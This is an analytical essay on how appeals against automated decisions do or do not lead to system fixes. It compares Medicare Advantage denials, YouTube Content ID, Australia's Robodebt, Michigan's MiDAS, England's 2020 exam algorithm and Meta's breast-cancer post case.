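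| Year | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals at least partly successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | under 6% | 7.5% | over 80% |
| 2022 | 7.4% | 9.9% | over 80% |
| 2023 | 6.4% | 11.7% | over 80% |
| 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |

Individual correction became more common. Insurers reversed about 9% of their denials in 2024, up from about 6% in 2019, because more people appealed. Yet the denial rate was higher in 2024 than in 2019.

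The denial rate is an imperfect test because some improvements raise it. UnitedHealth now requires prior authorisation for fewer services and has introduced a "gold card", which exempts doctors whose requests it nearly always approves. Both changes remove easy approvals from the count, which raises the denial rate. Counting denials per member avoids most of this problem. KFF's rates imply at most about ten denials per 100 members in 2019 and about 13 in 2024, so the loss of easy requests does not fully explain the rise in the denial rate.

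Denials might have risen even more without appeals. Members' health, the treatments doctors request and the insurers' costs all changed over these years, and no comparable group of insurers operated without an appeal process. The series is strong evidence that reversals don't automatically reduce denials, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

Figures for 2025 are not directly comparable with the earlier series. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The 2024 data cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and requests of every urgency, while the 2025 data come from six large insurers with 69% of enrolment, and the headline rates exclude urgent requests. The higher denial rate and lower reversal rate in 2025 therefore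 do not establish that denials increased or that appeals became less successful.

KFF also weighted the 2025 figures by each insurer's number of members, which gives more influence to companies that receive few requests per member and deny a large share of them. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives a million requests and denies 12.8%, UnitedHealth's rate in 2024, and the other receives three million and denies 4.2%, Elevance's rate that year. Together they deny 6.4% of all requests, but weighting the same decisions by membership gives an average of 8.5%.

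The new rules also let insurers publish percentages without the number of requests or appeals behind them. If insurers omit those counts, nobody can calculate how many denials people challenged in 2025 or update the bounds on wrong denials.

In the 2025 figures, insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in managed plans under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. Unlike Medicare Advantage, neither automatically sends a denial to an outside reviewer when the insurer upholds it. HHS OIG has suggested that this outside review may make Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more carefully. But UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans without automatic outside review, so differences between companies also matter.

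The insurer Centene is an especially clear example of a company not learning from appeals. It reversed 95.5% of appealed denials in 2024 and more than 90% in 2025, so it has either failed to find the cause of the faulty denials or decided to tolerate it.

Insurers say they are improving, and a group of them pledged in 2025 to make prior authorisation easier. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) contrasted such claims with the inspector general's findings. Those findings date from June 2024, a year before the pledge, so they cannot show whether it worked. CMS is testing the collection of figures by plan and type of service in 2026 and expects to require them from all plans in 2027, which should make later claims easier to check.

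### From a disputed bill to a repaired system

The inspector general's 2022 report documents a dispute that led to a system repair. An insurer refused to pay $668 for radiation therapy for a 74-year-old man with prostate cancer because its system found no prior authorisation for the date of treatment. The provider sent a screenshot proving that the insurer had given authorisation. The insurer discovered that its system had misread the authorised dates. It paid the bill and reported that it had updated the system.

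The software had misapplied a rule. The insurer had no reason to defend the mistake, and the screenshot left little to dispute. The case of the patient with the cane was harder, because giving everyone in the same position a walker would have meant abandoning the insurer's limit.

Another insurer's system chose the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. Nobody complained, and the insurer noticed the error only when the inspector general requested the file for an audit. The insurer then paid the $108 bill, found that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests, and began work on an automatic process to prevent it from happening again.

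Both cases concerned bills for treatment patients had already received, so the providers had money at stake. Because the cases come from a sample of denials, they show that such repairs happen but not how often.

Regulators could have used reversals more systematically. In 2018, HHS OIG reported that insurers had overturned about 75% of appealed denials of treatment and payment between 2014 and 2016, and recommended that CMS strengthen its oversight of appeals data. By March 2022, CMS had not done so. It had collected reversal rates for years, but this did not ensure that anyone investigated the causes.

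### Disputes on online platforms

YouTube's Content ID involves far more decisions than Medicare Advantage and far less human judgement. The system compares uploaded videos with recordings supplied by copyright owners. When it finds a match, it applies the response the owner chose, such as blocking the video or paying the owner the video's advertising income. YouTube's first copyright transparency report counted about 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021, more than 99% of them automatic. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of the claims and won 60% of those disputes.

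About 0.3% of Content ID claims ended in a reversal, compared with 9.3% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. The gap is mostly due to how often people appealed (0.5% of Content ID claims and 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials), since the reversal rates among appealed decisions are much closer. These figures do not show that Content ID is 30 times as accurate. Even if every dispute was decided correctly, the share of wrong claims could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.8%, because the undisputed claims could all be right or all be wrong.

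Patients who appeal are also in a very different position from uploaders. A patient may urgently need the treatment and usually has a doctor to make the case. An uploader may have lost only a few cents of advertising income, or may know that she copied the music. If she persists after losing a first dispute, the copyright owner can file a formal request to remove the video, which may lead to a penalty against her channel. A cautious uploader with a good case might therefore reasonably give up.

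The copyright owner reviews a dispute first and may earn money from the video if the claim stands. If the owner does not respond within 30 days, the claim lapses. An uploader can therefore win because the owner admitted a mistake, decided the video was not worth the trouble, or never read the dispute.

Outside review under the Digital Services Act has a similar complication. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body in Dublin, can decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the content in question. These rulings count against the platform, but they reflect how it treats the dispute body rather than whether its moderation was wrong.

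YouTube does connect disputes to later claims in one way, because it can withdraw Content ID from owners who repeatedly make false claims. That would help if someone had registered a recording they didn't own, since every video that used it would otherwise attract another claim. It does less for a critic who quotes ten seconds of a film in a review. The match is accurate and the claimant owns the film, but Content ID cannot determine whether the law permits the quotation. The critic has to dispute the claim, and so does the next one who quotes the same ten seconds.

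## Four histories of complaints about automated systems

Yearly totals can show that an insurer kept reversing its denials, but not who in the company read the reversals or why the denials continued. Inquiries and lawsuits can sometimes reveal this, because they obtain internal documents and make officials explain them. Four cases are documented well enough to compare: a debt-recovery scheme in Australia, a fraud detector in Michigan, the grading of school exams in England and the removal of a health post from Instagram.

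Three of these four histories are famous because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often organisations quietly correct their systems. They are better evidence of what can stop an organisation from fixing its system after someone successfully challenges a decision, and of what eventually leads to a fix.

### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only her earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. When the department had no fortnightly figures, it assumed she had earned the total in equal fortnightly amounts.

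Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 over 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. She then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she has no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $200. She was entitled to every payment. Averaging, however, spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each. At that income, her benefit would have been only $100:

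$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $100

The department concludes that it overpaid her by $400 in each of 13 fortnights and demands $5,200, although she owes nothing. The calculation would have been right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but most people on these benefits had irregular incomes, so the method did not work for most of them. This was a misapplied rule, because the law required a different calculation.

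People could ask the department to reconsider a debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed officials' decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which summarises the findings of the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reports that tribunal members set aside a number of debts based on averaged income in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017 one of them, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income was not sufficient evidence of a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt in that case from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain.

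The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. The official in charge of its appeals later admitted that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript from Parliament, the minister Bill Shorten cites the commission's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal had found averaging wrong for all or part of a debt. He cited it while attacking his political opponents, who had run the scheme.

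The tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that a government appeal would have moved the case to the second tier and made it public. By accepting each defeat, the department kept the reasoning from everyone else with an averaged debt, much as Galanter's repeat players concede single cases to protect a rule. In 2018 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, dropped an appeal against another such ruling after an internal legal note warned that the appeal would make the question of legality public.

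Officials had one respectable argument. Tribunal members disagreed about averaging, and an agency can't follow conflicting rulings all at once. But the department helped to preserve that disagreement by not telling members about the cases it had lost or its decisions not to appeal them. The commission found that the department accepted the rulings as legally correct, explicitly or tacitly, while "implementing them only as far as was convenient".

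Carney's reasoning did reach the Department of Social Services by another route, an article about the scheme that he published in April 2018. The article strengthened the doubts of an official there. In July the department decided to seek legal advice, and it received a law firm's draft in August. Nobody finalised the draft or briefed the minister, and the scheme was still raising debts more than a year later.

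The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal bodies, did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 the Department of Social Services at first withheld 2014 legal advice that averaging alone was unlawful, then misled the Ombudsman about how officials had dealt with it. In 2019 the head of the Department of Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a discussion of legality from a follow-up report.

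Two lawsuits finally made the government address whether averaging was legal. Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in February 2019, and Deanna Amato followed in June. The department recalculated Masterton's debt within days, and the commission concluded that the department was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. To defend the case, however, the department had to ask lawyers whether averaging was legal. In March they advised that Masterton had good prospects and suggested consulting more senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, who gave his opinion in September. In October another barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. The government stopped relying on averaging in November, 32 months after Carney's ruling, and closed the scheme in June 2020.

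The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and attributes the end of the scheme to the Federal Court's finding that it was unlawful. That is fair, but the government had already followed its own lawyers' advice and decided to stop income averaging. It had to get legal advice on whether averaging was lawful because of a court case, even though the department hoped to end that case without a judgment.

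The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that agencies identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommends publishing important first-tier rulings and considering a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. In March 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated decisions in the public service (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

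### MiDAS and the reopened files

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases in October 2013. By August 2015 it had wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The state wanted the system to save work, reduce fraud and raise revenue. It later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions and that the agency had automatically added large fines (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, 2024).

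An accused person could appeal only if she learned of the accusation in time. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice, which prevented timely appeals. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, some from as far back as 2007, so a letter might concern a job the person barely remembered.

Those who did appeal usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that appeals confirmed fraud in only 8% of cases, and describes this as a 92% error rate. The 92% figure is closer to a reversal rate, because it covers only accusations that people appealed.

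The state's own review of past cases provided better evidence because it did not depend on who had appealed. It found that 93% of the accusations it checked were wrong, but reports differ on which cases that figure covers. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies it to a first review of more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, whereas InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies it to findings that no human had reviewed.

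The narrower reading fits the other numbers better. By early 2017 the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings, which would be 93% of about 21,500 cases. An error rate of 93% across all 50,000 cases would mean about 46,500 false findings, but the claimants' lawyer expected only a little over 35,000 reversals in the end, or about 70% of the total.

The appeal figure and the review figure are almost identical because nearly every accusation was false, so the people who appealed could not be very different from the rest. Nobody could have known from the appeals alone that the accusations against people who did not appeal were nearly all false too.

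A car workers' union, a legal centre and several accused claimants sued in federal court and settled in early 2017. Bridge Michigan reports that the settlement required the agency to review every fraud case the computer had generated, affecting some 40,000 workers, and to notify people of accusations and let them respond. The review could help people who had never appealed or had missed the deadline. In the loan example, the equivalent would be the bank reopening the files of the other 37 returning residents.

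Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs in a second case could be compensated, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. Michigan Public (2022) reports that some people the system had wrongly accused were not eligible. A court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the last automatic accusations.

The reason those accusations stopped in August 2015 is less clear. Like the fines on Uber, the auditor's 2016 findings and the 2017 settlement came too late to have caused the change. They are a much more plausible cause of the reopened cases and the better notices.

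### Exam grades withdrawn after four days

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its summer exams. Teachers estimated each student's grade, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, adjusted the estimates using a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results. On 13 August students received their grades for A levels, the exams that largely decide university places. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' estimates, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*.

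A brilliant student at a school with poor past results was a misfit case. The model could work as intended and still lower her grade because hardly anyone from her school had earned an A before. An appeal was unlikely to help her if it considered only whether the exam board had followed procedure.

*A-Levels 2020* (2020), published by the higher education think tank HEPI three days before the results, objected to this limit. It argued that a student would lose her appeal because "a perverse process" had followed "its own flawed rules". It wanted students to be able to appeal on the ground that the grade itself was unfair, if they had convincing evidence. Australian law makes the same distinction between judicial review and merits review. On 6 August, Ofqual had added some examples of acceptable grounds, including one about the ability profile of students, but these did not amount to a general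 right to dispute an unfair grade.

The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, then promised that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published guidance on these appeals on Saturday 15 August and withdrew it within hours, PoliticsHome reported. By then, public anger was growing, and younger students were due to receive their GCSE grades the following Thursday. According to an analysis shared with the Observer, the algorithm alone would determine 97% of those grades.

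On Monday 17 August the government dropped the model. Students received the grade their teachers had given them, unless the model's was higher. Williamson said he wanted to offer young people certainty. Ofqual's chair later told a parliamentary committee that the prospect of appeals had not been enough to save the policy. He doubted that a different model would have done better, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had withdrawn similar ones.

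The appeal process was never properly tested, because students ultimately received the higher of the two grades. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* counts the appeals made that summer, but its statistics are weak evidence of whether appeals would have corrected the model's mistakes.

Withdrawing the model was quick and reached everyone, including students who would never have appealed. But because each student kept the higher of two grades, grades rose overall and teachers' overestimates stood. Individual appeals could in principle have distinguished brilliant students from those whose teachers had been too optimistic, though perhaps not for hundreds of thousands of grades before university places filled up. The statistics regulator's review of the model came too late to affect the decision, since Civil Service World's *Stats regulator to review Ofqual algorithm used to award A-Level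 grades* reported its launch only after the reversal.

### A breast cancer post and a better classifier

In the fourth case, one person's appeal did lead to a technical change. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram about the signs of breast cancer for Pink October, an annual awareness campaign. Five of the picture's eight photographs showed women's nipples. Facebook (now Meta) generally banned such images but expressly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. Its nudity classifier removed the post anyway, misapplying the rule.

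The user appealed to the company without success. It is unclear whether a person looked at the appeal, because the company had said that not all appeals would receive human review. The user then went to the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review some of its decisions about posts. After the Board chose the case, the company found its mistake and restored the post in December, too late for the October campaign.

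The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* records that the company then asked the Board to drop the case because nobody disagreed about the post any longer. The Board refused, holding that a disagreement needed to exist only at the time the user exhausted the company's appeal process. The company's concession therefore did not end the inquiry, whereas in Australia the government had been able to keep awkward questions away from a higher tribunal by conceding.

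In January 2021 the Board recommended that the company improve its detection of text in images, let users appeal automated nudity removals to a human, and continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject such recommendations.

Meta accepted the Board's first recommendation but disputed its explanation of the error. The Board believed that the classifier had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Meta denies this in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. Some people add those words to banned images to get them past the software, so Meta couldn't exempt every post that contained them. Meta thought the main difficulty was that the classifier had few awareness posts to learn from, because they were rare compared with posts that broke the nudity rules. The Board could tell from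 one post that the decision was wrong, but fixing the classifier required engineers who knew how it worked.

Meta introduced improved detection in July 2021. Over 30 days in February and March 2023, it sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. If that month was typical, the change affected about 30,000 posts a year. The Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 Transparency Report* attributes another 1,000 posts, over 28 days in March and April, to a second classifier for health content.

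The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) combines these figures and credits the changes with preventing the automatic removal of 3,500 posts. That is a large effect for one complaint, but the total counts posts sent to human reviewers, who may have removed some of them, and the two measurement periods overlap by about a week. Nobody can tell whether the changes fixed most of the errors or only a few without knowing how many awareness posts Meta still removed. Both counts came from Meta, which acknowledged in November 2023 that it had lacked consistent quantitative data on the Board's influence (Meta, 2023).

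Such mistakes continued after the improvement. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* (2024) concerns a video that a woman posted on Facebook in 2014, which taught women to check their breasts for cancer. Meta removed it nine years later and restored it only after the Board drew attention to her appeal. By then Meta had declined to guarantee that users could appeal automated nudity removals to a human. It said it already did the recommended audit work, but published nothing to demonstrate this.

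Very few appeals receive the attention that the Brazilian post did. The Board received 398,597 appeals in 2023 and issued 53 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. It chooses cases that may affect many other people, so its process is better suited to finding faults in a system than to correcting individual decisions. Meta decides what to do about any faults the Board finds. By May 2024, the Board had made 266 recommendations, and published information showed that Meta had carried out 75 of them fully or in part.

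### How the changes came about

| | People who complained | Change to the system | What came before the change | People who had not complained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Many won at the tribunal | Averaging stopped in November 2019 | Two court cases and the legal advice they prompted | A class action began that month |
| MiDAS | Most who appealed won | Automatic accusations ended in August 2015 | Cause unclear | The state reviewed old cases |
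| Exam grades | Almost no time to appeal | Model dropped after four days | Public anger | Everyone kept the higher grade |
| Instagram | Post restored after two months | Better detection from July 2021 | The Board's recommendation | More posts went to human reviewers |

When one person wins a case, precedent is supposed to help the next person with the same problem. In Australia it did not, because the next person could not read the ruling and the department did not treat it as a reason to stop. Publishing rulings would solve the first problem but only part of the second. Claimants could cite earlier cases and journalists could count how often the government lost, but an agency could still concede debts one at a time.

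The fastest change came through publicity, in England, but Robodebt had attracted hostile press coverage by early 2017 and continued for almost three more years. This may be partly because hundreds of thousands of students in England received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' estimates. Welfare recipients received their Robodebt letters separately, and many felt ashamed. The Royal Commission also criticised politicians for setting taxpayers against people on benefits. If public sympathy determines which systems attract attention, publicity will be a poor guide to which ones make the most mistakes.

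A lawsuit can succeed without that sympathy, but someone needs the money or backing to bring it. In Michigan, a union and a legal centre helped secure a review of thousands of other people's cases. In Australia, two Federal Court cases made the government settle whether averaging was lawful, which hundreds of tribunal rulings had not done. One likely reason is that a public judgment could end the whole scheme, while a tribunal defeat cost the department only one debt.

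Audits can reach people who don't know that anything has gone wrong, as Michigan's review did, but they depend on honest information. The Australian Ombudsman relied heavily on an assurance from the Department of Social Services that Robodebt was lawful. The commission therefore recommended giving departments a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information from them.

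Of these routes, only internal engineering improved an automated system instead of ending its use. Meta's decision was easier than the Australian government's because Meta already agreed that the post should have stayed up. For the government, accepting the tribunal's reasoning would have meant giving up a method that was supposed to save it a great deal of money.

Engineers can also look for errors before anyone complains. In 2023 Meta reported that it had improved a tool that ranks removals likely to be mistaken, so that the company can reverse them. A user whose post is restored this way has no reason to appeal, so the correction will not show up in the Board's caseload.
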